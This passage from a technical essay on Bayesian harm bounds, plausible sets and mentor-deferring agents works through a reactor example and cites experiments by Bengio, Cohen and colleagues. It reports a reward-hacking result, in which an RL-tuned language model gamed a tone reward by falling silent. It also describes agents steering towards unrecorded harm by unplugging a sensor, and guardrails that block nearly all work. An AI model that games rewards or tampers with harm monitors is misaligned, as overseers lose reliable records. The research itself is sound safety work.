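The 95 per cent is a probability over the data that the true environment might produce. Unlike Doob's theorem, this result does not assume that the truth is a random draw from the prior. A prior that gives the truth very little weight lowers the floor, but the chance that the floor fails is still at most δ. The earlier limit from Markov's inequality was weaker in this respect, because it described only the controller's own credences. The floor also holds at all times simultaneously, so an operator can consult the guardrail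 every second for years without raising the chance of failure above 5 per cent.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice, and Bengio and co-authors construct a case that comes close to the limit. To put their case in terms of a plant, suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and assigns a 5 per cent chance to a warning light coming on at the first start-up. The only rival hypothesis assigns it a 100 per cent chance. After that, the observations are coin flips, to which both hypotheses assign the same probabilities. The light comes on one time in twenty. When it does, the credence in the true hypothesis drops to 0.0055, and the coin flips cannot restore it because they do not favour either hypothesis.

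### The weak bound

A floor under the credence in the truth gives an upper limit on harm. Whenever the floor holds, P(*h*\* | *D*) divided by δ · P(*h*\*) is at least 1, so multiplying *q*(*h*\*) by this ratio cannot reduce it. The true hypothesis is also one of those in the model class, so its product of credence and harm is at most the largest such product. Together these steps give Proposition 4.3:

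*q*(*h*\*) ≤ max P(*h* | *D*) · *q*(*h*) / (δ · P(*h*\*)), taking the maximum over every hypothesis *h*

Suppose that the reactor's controller began with ten hypotheses instead of three, each with a prior of 0.1, and that after updating on the log its credences in the other seven are close to zero. The credences in A, B and C are still 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. C has the largest product, 0.005. The true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 whichever it is, so with δ = 0.05 the divisor is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The bound is therefore 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

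Besides C, the division by δ · P(*h*\*) contributes to this poor result, because it makes every action look riskier, including the safe ones. Even if the controller were certain that the cooling system was sound, an action with a one in ten thousand chance of causing harm would have a bound of 0.0001/0.005 = 0.02, twice the guardrail's threshold of 0.01.

### The plausible set and the strong bound

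The strong bound uses the floor to decide which hypotheses to consider, but leaves their probabilities of harm unchanged. It relies on a construction from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which used it for a system that learns to imitate a person.

The system ranks all hypotheses by credence. For each one, it adds up the credence of that hypothesis and every hypothesis ranked above it. The *plausible set* contains the hypotheses whose own credence is at least a fraction α of this running total. For the reactor, the calculation gives:

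| Hypothesis | Credence | Running total | Credence as a share of running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| B, partly fouled | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| C, pump close to seizing | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.5 |

Now choose α below δ · P(*h*\*). With probability at least 1 − δ, the credence in the truth never falls below δ · P(*h*\*), so it always exceeds α. The running total is never more than 1, so the true hypothesis's share of it is at least as large as its credence. The true hypothesis is therefore in the plausible set at all times (Proposition 4.4), and its probability of harm cannot exceed the highest one in the set. This is Proposition 4.5. If α < δ · P(*h*\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

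*q*(*h*\*) ≤ max *q*(*h*), taking the maximum over the plausible set

With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1, α has to be below 0.005. Any such value keeps C in the set, since C's share is 0.01. The bound is then 0.5, and the guardrail blocks the action. With α = 0.05 instead, C drops out, B becomes the most pessimistic hypothesis left, and the bound falls to 0.001. The guardrail would allow the action, but the guarantee would be nearly worthless. As Cohen and co-authors state the theorem, the truth stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/P(*h*\*), which here is only one half.

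The limit of one half on the failure probability has to hold whichever hypothesis is true, including C. That figure may seem absurd because the controller gives a credence of just 0.01 to the one hypothesis it would leave out, but 0.01 is the right figure only if the controller's credences are calibrated.

The strong bound is much tighter than the weak one when the evidence is good. A controller certain of A would get a bound of 0.0001 instead of 0.02. But C counts in full as long as it is in the set, whether its credence is 0.01 or 0.9, so the bound can change by a factor of five hundred when one hypothesis enters or leaves the set.

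Whether the plausible set contains the true hypothesis does not depend on which action the agent proposes. An agent could therefore propose a million actions without finding one whose true risk exceeds the guardrail's bound, unless the true hypothesis is outside the set, which is the 5 per cent failure case. This is an advantage over a single fitted model, whose errors a planner tends to exploit. The advantage depends on exact credences and exact probabilities of harm. Bengio and co-authors list as an open problem how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate. They also warn that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. The guardrail must still search the set for its most pessimistic member each time the agent proposes an action.

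### How small δ should be

The designers choose δ, and 0.05 is too large for most guardrails. Suppose the guardrail allows *n* actions, each with a bound no higher than its threshold. The probability that at least one of them causes harm is then at most

δ + *n* × threshold

For a single action and a threshold of 0.01, the bound is 0.06, most of which comes from δ. To keep the bound close to the threshold, an operator would need a δ of perhaps 0.001, which requires an α below 0.0001 when the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1.

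The formula adds δ only once, however many actions the guardrail allows, but it adds the threshold for every action. After a hundred actions with bounds close to 0.01, the limit on total harm would exceed 1 whatever the value of δ. A failure of the guarantee may also involve more than one bad decision. In the warning light example, the credence in the truth stays low forever, so a guardrail with too large an α would repeat its mistake every time the same danger came up.

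### The prior on the truth sets α

Choosing α is harder, because it requires a lower limit on the prior of the true hypothesis, which nobody can identify. This limit is easy to find for a finite class with a uniform prior. Cohen and co-authors illustrate their method with about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. With a uniform prior, this would put the probability of ever losing the true hypothesis at about five in a billion. For other priors, they suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior on the true hypothesis, but say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating that prior.

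Bengio says the bounds assume "a sufficiently broad prior". A broader prior is more likely to include the true hypothesis. But the prior probabilities must add up to 1, so a broader prior usually leaves less for each hypothesis, and α has to shrink too.

A common way to spread a prior over an enormous class is to favour simple hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic AI system called Scientist AI, prefers hypotheses with shorter descriptions among those that fit the data. Cohen and co-authors give the example of a prior that halves with each extra bit in the program that computes a hypothesis. Suppose that the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits. That is 125 bytes, about one long sentence of plain text, and surely too short for a chemical plant. Ignoring a constant factor, its prior is

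2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻³⁰²

With δ = 0.05, α has to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³.

The plausible set is always finite, but with such an α it can be enormous. Each new member raises the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. For small α, the number of members is therefore at most about

1 + ln(1/*c*) / α

where *c* is the highest credence of any hypothesis. If *c* is 0.9 and α is 0.004, the limit is 27 hypotheses. With the α for a truth of 1,000 bits, it is about 2 × 10³⁰¹. No computer could check such a set member by member, so the guardrail would need some way to find the most pessimistic hypothesis without listing the others.

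Data shrink the set slowly. A false hypothesis that is 1,000 bits long, like the true one, starts with the same credence. Even when the true hypothesis has nearly all the credence, the false one stays in the set until the data favour the true one by a factor of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁴. By comparison, the reactor's log favours a sound pump over a failing one by a factor of only ninety, which is less than 2⁷. If each reading favoured the true hypothesis by a hundredth of a bit on average, removing that one false hypothesis would take about 100,000 readings.

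Some false hypotheses would never be excluded from the plausible set. Suppose we add an exception to the true hypothesis, saying that the reactor explodes if the controller raises the feed rate next Tuesday, and that this exception takes 50 extra bits to write down. Until Tuesday, the new hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as the truth, so its credence stays at 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, times the truth's. Once the truth has most of the credence, that is still hundreds of orders of magnitude above α. Someone could write a similar exception for any action on any day, so the bound would be close to 1 for every action. Bengio and co-authors note that some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still treat harmless actions as harmful. In their simulation, a very small α led the guardrail to reject almost every action.

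### Starting the clock later

Cohen and co-authors suggest a partial remedy: let the system learn under supervision from a long stretch of data, then use the resulting posterior as the prior in the theorem. This is valid because *W* is a supermartingale from any starting point. If the truth has a credence of 0.5 when the controller takes over, α only has to be below 0.025 for a δ of 0.05. The hypothesis with the exception for Tuesday, with a credence of about 10⁻¹⁵, is then far outside the set.

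How quickly the credence in the true hypothesis rises depends on what its rivals predict. If half of the hypotheses by weight confidently predict one outcome and the other half confidently predict the opposite, a single observation nearly doubles the credence in the true hypothesis. In the worst case that Cohen and co-authors describe, each rival's predictions differ from those of the true hypothesis at only one moment, and that moment is different for each rival. The data then eliminate the rivals one at a time, and each elimination barely raises the credence in the true hypothesis.

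A later start also does not tell the designers what credence the truth has reached, because they can see every hypothesis's credence but not which hypothesis is true. At most one hypothesis can have a credence above 0.5, so assuming that the truth has passed that level means assuming that the leading hypothesis is true. Assuming only that the truth has a credence of at least 0.01 leaves at most a hundred candidates. For the reactor, starting from today's credences could make matters worse. If C is true, its credence is now 0.01 instead of its prior of 0.1, so α would have to be below 0.0005.

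The remedy therefore seems useful mainly when the designers have evidence from outside the calculation that the true hypothesis is among the leading ones. Without that evidence, they have replaced an assumption about the prior with one about the posterior.

### A test that needs no prior for the truth

The designers can avoid estimating the prior on the truth by comparing each hypothesis's credence with its own prior. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) keep every hypothesis whose credence is more than δ times its prior. By Ville's inequality, the true hypothesis passes this test at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, if its prior is not zero. The highest probability of harm among the hypotheses that pass is then a valid bound, by the same reasoning as before.

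By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis fails the test at δ = 0.05 when the average likelihood over the whole class, weighted by the prior, is at least twenty times its own likelihood. When the reactor's controller starts with ten hypotheses, the average likelihood of the log is about 0.001. This is ten times C's likelihood of 0.0001, so C stays and the bound is 0.5. When the controller starts with only three hypotheses, the average is 0.0033, which is 33 times C's likelihood, so C fails and the bound drops to 0.001.

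C has a credence of 0.01 in both cases, but its prior was 0.1 in one and one third in the other. The strong bound can give the same pair of answers, since α can take any value up to 0.0167 when the prior is one third. This is uncomfortable because the pump's log is the same and only the list of rivals has changed. Reducing δ to 0.001 removes the difference here, since C then stays in both cases.

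Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tried the method on an urn with 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 draws, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the urn held more green balls than red, even though the experimenter could check the result after every draw. A very inaccurate prior made the confidence sets wider but did not invalidate them.

The test ignores how small a hypothesis's prior was, so it never excludes a hypothesis for complexity alone. This is a drawback in a rich model class, where infinitely many hypotheses can pass. For example, the hypothesis with the exception for Tuesday has the same likelihood as the true hypothesis, so it passes whenever the true one does.

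### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) extends the same argument to continuous model classes, such as one with a hypothesis for every possible failure rate. Its confidence sets are based on comparing likelihoods, so no single hypothesis needs a positive prior.

Kirschner and colleagues also allow an approximate posterior. The proof that *W* is a supermartingale requires only that the values of the average *a*(*z*) add up to at most 1, so any other forecast works too if the system makes it before seeing the observation. They therefore replace the exact average with forecasts from a sampled posterior, or even from a single fitted model, and keep the same δ. Poor forecasts usually give the data a lower probability, so they exclude fewer hypotheses. Suppose the controller with three hypotheses could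 only approximate its posterior, and its forecasts gave the log a probability of 0.0015 instead of 0.0033. The factor against C would be 15 instead of 33, so C would not be excluded, and the error would have made the guardrail more cautious.

This extension is probably the most useful, because nobody can compute an exact posterior for a real plant. It still requires the exact likelihood of each hypothesis and a search for the most pessimistic hypothesis that remains. Kirschner and co-authors study statistical estimation and do not solve that search problem.

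*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) builds caution into the agent itself, which hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimising risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy does not trigger any low-complexity event before a mentor has triggered that same event.

Bengio's group has moved away from taking the maximum over hypotheses. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train one predictor to approximate the posterior, and the guardrail tests that predictor's estimate of harm. This avoids the search for a cautious hypothesis, but the guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the true environment. For the reactor, a perfect predictor of this kind would give the average of 0.00518, not the strong bound of 0.5.

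## What caution costs and how a mentor can reduce the cost

With the strong bound, the reactor's controller leaves the feed rate unchanged because of a hypothesis with a credence of only 0.01. If the pump is sound, the plant has lost an hour of extra output unnecessarily. One such loss is small, but a guardrail that blocks nearly every action is useless, and its users would probably switch it off.

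### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game they call the exploding bandit, which has ten slot-machine arms. The agent can see which of ten possible features each arm has. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add 1 to an arm's average reward. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis, and all start with the same prior. The researchers drew new features and a new hidden list for each episode.

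A reward above a fixed limit counts as harm, because it makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The limit is about 4.1, the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. Pulling an arm with an average reward of 2 therefore causes an explosion about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for an average of 3 and 45 per cent for an average of 4. Bengio and co-authors made the more rewarding arms more dangerous to imitate cases where a user's aim, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward, updates its credences after every pull and has at most 25 pulls. If the guardrail rejects all ten arms, the episode ends.

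The researchers compared four guardrails, and tried the one based on the plausible set with several values of α:

| Guardrail | Figure compared with the threshold | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis (for comparison only) | Harm under the actual hidden list | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Posterior predictive | Average harm over all lists, weighted by credence | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true hypothesis |
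| Bound for independent data | Harm under the list with the largest product of credence and harm | Few | Low |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Highest harm in a large set | Few | Low |
| Plausible set, middling α | Highest harm in a smaller set | Similar to the average, sometimes more | Similar to the average, sometimes less |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Harm under one or a few leading lists | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then cut short by early deaths |

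The cautious guardrails prevented deaths mainly by refusing to let the agent play. At intermediate values of α, the plausible set had no consistent advantage over the simple average. Bengio describes these as toy settings where a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly, so approximation errors cannot explain the refusals.

### Why the guardrail stops the game so early

The true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024 here, so the theorem behind the plausible set requires an α below about 0.00005 for a δ of 0.05. Once α reaches 1/1,024, or about 0.001, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing.

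Before the first pull, all 1,024 lists have the same credence, so the *n*th list in the ranking makes up 1/*n* of the running total. Any α small enough to carry a guarantee therefore keeps every list in the plausible set. In the most pessimistic list, all ten features count towards the reward. Under that list, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 allows an arm only if it has at most two features. Each arm has each feature with probability one half, so in about 57 per cent of episodes no arm is allowed and the guardrail ends the episode before the first pull. With a threshold of 0.01, this happens in about 90 per cent of episodes. By the same calculation, a guardrail that uses the average and a threshold of 0.1 would end fewer than 1 per cent of episodes at this point.

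The guardrail for independent data starts from the same position. When all credences are equal, the list with the largest product of credence and harm is the most pessimistic one.

When the threshold is 0.1 or lower, every α with a guarantee stops more than half of the episodes at the first check. The test is harsh because the agent starts with no knowledge, whereas a real controller would start with some. But even in the episodes that continue, the agent learns little, because it can pull only arms with one or two features, and those rewards give no information about the other eight or nine.

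Bengio and co-authors also checked how often the highest estimate in the plausible set was at least as high as the true probability of harm, using an agent that chose arms at random, with no refusals or deaths. For larger α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem promises, but this result came from the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less. For actions with a true probability of harm of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

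A richer model class makes overcaution worse. The bandit has only 1,024 hypotheses, and enough pulls of varied arms would separate most of them. A class that can describe a chemical plant also contains hypotheses that predict exceptions, such as an explosion next Tuesday. If the guardrail blocks the action, the agent never collects the data that could refute them. Bengio and co-authors list this problem first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor, a trusted person or policy able to act in the agent's place, could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

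### A pessimistic agent that can defer

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already described an agent with such a mentor. The agent maximises reward and plans its own actions, so it needs no separate guardrail or definition of harm, but it does need a trusted mentor.

The agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by credence and adds them to a set in that order, starting with the most credible, until their total credence exceeds a number β. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis in this set. With β = 0.95, the reactor's controller would consider a sound cooling system (A) and fouled pipes (B), which together have a credence of 0.99, and would ignore the failing pump (C). With any β above 0.99, it would also consider C.

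At each step, the agent also decides whether to defer to the mentor. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behaviour, at random according to its credences, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. It hands over control if this reward exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random positive margin. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mentor would earn 0.7, the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent then defers with probability 0.1. It always defers when its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

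Their safety theorem concerns *unprecedented events*, meaning anything that has not yet happened in the agent's history. Take any such event *E*, and let *h*_E be the true hypothesis with one change: after *E* happens, every reward is zero for ever. The probability that the agent itself ever causes the first occurrence of *E* is then at most

(1 − β) / P(*h*_E)

The proof uses the same kind of exception that makes a guardrail overcautious. Until *E* happens, *h*_E fits the data exactly as well as the truth, so the ratio of their credences stays fixed. The credence in the truth is unlikely to fall far below its prior, so the credence in *h*_E is also unlikely to fall far below its own prior. As long as the credence in *h*_E exceeds 1 − β, the credences of the other hypotheses cannot add up to more than β, so *h*_E stays in the set. Any plan that triggers *E* immediately then has a worst-case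 value of zero. The agent either finds a plan with a better worst case or defers.

A mentor makes this caution less limiting. If the mentor raises the feed rate and rewards continue, this refutes the hypothesis that raising it ends all reward, and the agent can consider raising it too. With a guardrail but no mentor, such evidence arises only by accident.

The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the model class contains the true world model. The class must also contain the altered versions of that model, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every world model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory. Some program within similar limits must be able to detect the event, but the designers need not know the program or have thought of the event. Real rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent never receives the zero reward it tries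 to avoid.

The required β can be extremely close to 1. If *h*_E has a prior of 0.0001, keeping the failure probability at 5 per cent takes a β of 0.999995. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to write down, β has to match 1 to about three hundred decimal places. This is another form of the difficulty of choosing α, and Cohen and Hutter propose the same remedy, a long initial period in which the mentor acts.

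Two further results concern usefulness. With probability 1, the agent's expected reward at least matches the mentor's in the limit, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. Besides realizability for the environment, both results require the agent's class of mentor models to contain the mentor's actual policy. Neither result gives a rate of convergence, so deferral could stay frequent for longer than any plant will run.

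The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives one half. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half of the time, whatever the value of β. This is welcome here, but it also shows that the safety theorem restricts only the first occurrence of an event, not how often it happens afterward. If an operator vents the reactor once a year, venting has a precedent and the theorem no longer restricts it. Venting twice within an hour would still be unprecedented, so the theorem covers it, but with a weaker guarantee, because an exception that takes longer to describe usually has a lower prior.

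### Learning to act like the mentor

The system can also learn to imitate the mentor, as in the imitator for which Cohen and colleagues devised the plausible set. Each hypothesis is then a model of the mentor that assigns a probability to every action in every situation. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the plausible set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands control to the mentor.

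Suppose the set contains two hypotheses about a plant operator. Under the first, the operator raises the feed rate with probability 0.7 and holds it with probability 0.3. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator raises the rate with probability 0.4, holds it with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.3. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the operator would be, so it never chooses an action the operator would never take.

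The researchers simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. During 32,768 time steps, in most of which nobody wanted a restaurant, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs, although each would have quit once the evidence of wrong recommendations reached odds of 100 to 1.

The proven limits are much weaker than this performance. The expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, over all time, is at most

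*m* · α⁻³ · (24 / P(*h*\*) + 12)

where *m* is the number of possible actions and P(*h*\*) is the prior of the true hypothesis about the person. Because the sum is finite, queries must become rare. But for the travel agent, with 17 actions, about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum could not exceed 32,768 in the simulation even if the imitator asked at every step. Another theorem shows that events which are unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the imitator does. With the same numbers, it gives a limit below 1 only for events rarer than about one in ten to the power of 27 quintillion. The exact protection for actions with zero probability seems more useful than either formula.

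An imitator does not need a model of its environment, so the theorems on queries and on matching the person assume nothing about the environment. But the theorem on unlikely events requires the environment and the person to respond to an action the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it. All the results on resemblance require the model class to contain the person's true policy. Cohen and co-authors concede that this is often unrealistic, because a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real demonstrator.

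### Staying close to an imitation

Language-model developers use a looser form of imitation. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further into an agent that earns rewards but is penalised for departing from the base model. The penalty is usually a KL divergence, which measures how strongly, on average, the agent's actions indicate that they came from the agent rather than the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty may fail to prevent novel behaviour if the base model is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person.

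Part of the problem is that an agent can be close to an imitation of a trusted operator without being close to the operator. Suppose the operator never disables an alarm, but an imitation trained on limited data gives this a small probability. An agent that copies the imitation perfectly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operator, because the agent sometimes does something the operator never does.

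A reward-maximising agent can exploit that small probability. For every hypothesis about the operator, a rich model class contains another in which the operator behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then does whatever maximises the agent's reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If this change takes 29 bits to describe, the imitation gives the altered behaviour a probability of at least about 1 in 2²⁹. The agent can therefore adopt that behaviour after the event with a total divergence of about 29 bits, or 20 nats, no matter how long it continues.

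More training data hardly helps an imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. The added data includes the simplest unprecedented events, but Cohen and co-authors prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a simple one always remains.

An experiment tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher and earned a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. A copy of the base model wrote those replies. With a total divergence budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget at the beginning to switch to silence, and staying silent afterwards added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo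 compared transcripts, it judged the base model better in 89 per cent of pairs.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent also moved towards silence, but less completely. A policy that stays within 10 nats of human teachers should roughly match behaviour found in at least one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers repeatedly ignore a student who says "I didn't want to bother you" even that often. The agent was therefore probably much further from human behaviour than from the model of it.

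The experiment shows an agent using a small allowance to move a predictive model into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It does not confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best policy.

The proposed repair is to measure the policy's divergence from the cautious imitator instead of from the Bayesian average. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the plausible set gives it. If the set contains the truth, that probability is at most the person's own, so any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the person. A Bayesian average can be slightly positive for an action that the true hypothesis rules out, which leaves the agent free to take it. Averaging causes the opposite problem with harm, where the average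 can be low even though one hypothesis predicts danger.

Sometimes no policy stays within the budget, and the agent has to ask for help. Nobody has tested this solution on a language model, because Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable way to approximate the cautious imitator. They suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step. Where a catastrophe is possible, however, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

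### What the mentor must know and do

These schemes require less of a mentor than ordinary supervision does. A supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions has to recognise them, and a capable agent may propose plans whose danger nobody can see. The mentor only has to know a safe action and take it when the agent defers. For example, a plant operator may not know which of a thousand valve settings would cause an explosion, but may still run the plant safely for years using three familiar ones.

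The mentor still has to be available at any time and act quickly enough. This could be hard in a plant where pressure rises within seconds, and harder once requests are so rare that the operator is out of practice. The agent may also hand over the reactor in a state that the operator would never have created. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem rules out the agent causing an event that has never happened before, but it doesn't rule out the mentor causing one, so a fatal mistake by the mentor after a bad handover would not violate the theorem.

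*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, by Ebtekar and Cohen, describes a later design in which the agent maximises the ordinary average over its hypotheses instead of searching for the worst one. Its caution comes from hypotheses that allow a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that already earns close to 1 therefore has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. With *L* = 100, a 0.005 probability of ending up at −100 for good lowers expected value by about 0.5, while a controller that earns 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 from raising the feed rate. If even the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor.

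This is close to an expected-utility theorist's advice to assign catastrophe an enormous negative utility and then use the average. It avoids one computationally demanding search, but the underlying Bayesian calculation is still intractable for any rich model class. The true environment must also still be in that class.

The new agent can also have several mentors. The number of times it does noticeably worse than its best mentor in the first *T* steps is guaranteed to grow at most slightly faster than *T*^(2/3), apart from constants that increase steeply with *L*. Adding a mentor can raise the standard of performance, but it can also weaken the protection, because one reckless mentor is enough to set a precedent.

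The agent also hands control to its mentors at random so that it can learn from them. In the schedule for which Ebtekar and Cohen prove the rate, a handover begins with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t* and lasts for a number of steps that grows slowly with *t*. For an agent that looks about a hundred steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), after a million steps each handover would last about 230 steps, with about 100 steps between handovers. The mentors would still be in control roughly 70 per cent of the time. Their share would fall to about 26 per cent after a billion steps and 4 per cent after a trillion.

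## Hypotheses that the data cannot tell apart

A mentor's demonstration helps the system learn only if its hypotheses disagree about the result. Some hypotheses agree about everything that has happened so far. To compare two hypotheses *g* and *h*, we can divide Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other, which cancels the denominator:

P(*g* | *D*) / P(*h* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *g*) / P(*D* | *h*)] · [P(*g*) / P(*h*)]

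If two hypotheses assign the same probability to each past observation, their likelihood ratio is 1, so the ratio of their credences equals the ratio of their priors. Both credences can rise as the data eliminate other hypotheses, but they rise by the same factor.

### Grue emeralds and a frozen valve

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence up to then equally well. But they predict different colors for emeralds first examined later.

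Goodman argued that whether the grue hypothesis is more complicated than the green one depends on the vocabulary. We need a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Priors that favour short programs have the same weakness, since a program's length depends on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing the language.

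The Solomonoff prior halves a program's weight with each extra bit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) examines the usual defence of this prior, which is that versions of it in different programming languages converge as data accumulate. But nobody can compute the prior exactly, and the paper argues that computable approximations to it need not converge. Even guaranteed convergence would allow a limited number of mistakes, and a single mistake may be unacceptable in a reactor.

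Grue-like hypotheses can also be sensible. Suppose the reactor has a relief valve that has opened every time the pressure rose too high. One hypothesis is that it always opens, and another is that it sticks when the outside temperature is below −20°C because the grease stiffens. The plant has never been colder than −12°C. If the priors were 0.09 and 0.01, ten years of successful openings leave the ratio at nine to one. Once the data have eliminated every other hypothesis, the controller has a credence of 0.1 that the valve will stick on the first night below −20°C, and another mild winter would not change that. An engineer could find out which hypothesis is true by testing a spare valve in an industrial freezer.

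Bengio and colleagues' theorem for independent data assumes that no two hypotheses describe the same distribution. It therefore does not cover these two, which describe the same distribution in a climate that never reaches −20°C. Their bound for dependent data allows indistinguishable hypotheses and handles them by keeping both.

### Harm that occurred and harm that the log shows

Bengio and co-authors apply this to a case where the definition of harm is in doubt. A system learns about harm through a recording process, such as a pressure sensor that writes to a log. Harm could mean that the pressure exceeded its limit, which we call the *event hypothesis*, or that the log shows an excess, which we call the *log hypothesis*. The two hypotheses agree about everything else.

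Let the event hypothesis have a prior of 0.02 and the log hypothesis a prior of 0.08. While the sensor works, the log shows excess pressure exactly when it occurs, so both hypotheses give every entry the same probability. After ten thousand correct entries, the log hypothesis is still four times as probable as the event hypothesis, so keeping accurate records does not teach the system that they are about real pressure.

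A recording failure favors the log hypothesis even more. Suppose someone unplugs the sensor, the pressure passes its limit and bursts a pipe, and the log shows a normal reading. The event hypothesis gave that reading a probability of, say, 0.001, because it implies that the log follows the pressure. The log hypothesis includes the unplugged cable and gave the reading 0.999. The ratio of the event hypothesis to the log hypothesis falls from 1:4 to about 1:4,000. The log hypothesis is now the true one in the technical sense, because it describes how the data arise, but the people near the reactor care about the pressure.

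An agent could cause such a failure itself. Bengio and co-authors describe an agent that steers towards rarely reached states where harm occurs but goes unrecorded. A guardrail that used only the log hypothesis would let the agent unplug the sensor and then overheat the reactor.

A guardrail that averages the probability of harm across hypotheses might stop the plan, depending on the prior. Suppose the event hypothesis gives the plan a 0.9 probability of harm, the log hypothesis gives it zero, and the two share all the credence. With prior odds of one to four for the event hypothesis against the log hypothesis, the average is 0.18, which is above the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail blocks the plan. If the odds had been one to a thousand, the average would be 0.0009 and the guardrail would allow it. Adding more correct records would not change the decision in either case.

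The plausible set can protect against the plan in both cases if α is small enough. The log hypothesis generates the data, so with probability at least 1 − δ its credence never falls below δ times its prior. Until the first recording failure, the credence of the event hypothesis changes by the same factor, so it also stays at or above δ times its own prior. Any α below δ times the smaller prior keeps both hypotheses in the set until then. With δ = 0.05 and priors of 0.02 and 0.08, this means any α below 0.001.

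Suppose the event hypothesis also counts tampering with the sensor as harm. The highest probability of harm in the set is then close to 1 for any action that would probably disable the sensor. The guardrail therefore blocks these actions, even though the system never learns that the event hypothesis is the one its designers intended.

The protection covers only the first tampering. After a failure, the event hypothesis may drop out of the set, and the guardrail might then allow the next attempt. A sensor that ices over by itself could have the same effect. If α were a thousand times smaller, the event hypothesis would stay in the set after the failure described above, but so would many far-fetched hypotheses that make harmless actions look dangerous.

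Better records do not remove the problem. The designers could hire an inspector to correct the log, and the first correction would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that harm is whatever the sensor writes. But the inspector's report is also a record, so the hypothesis that harm is whatever the inspector reports would fit all the data. No equivalent of the freezer test is possible here, because any label the system learns from must reach it through some recording process.

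### Christiano's malign prior argument

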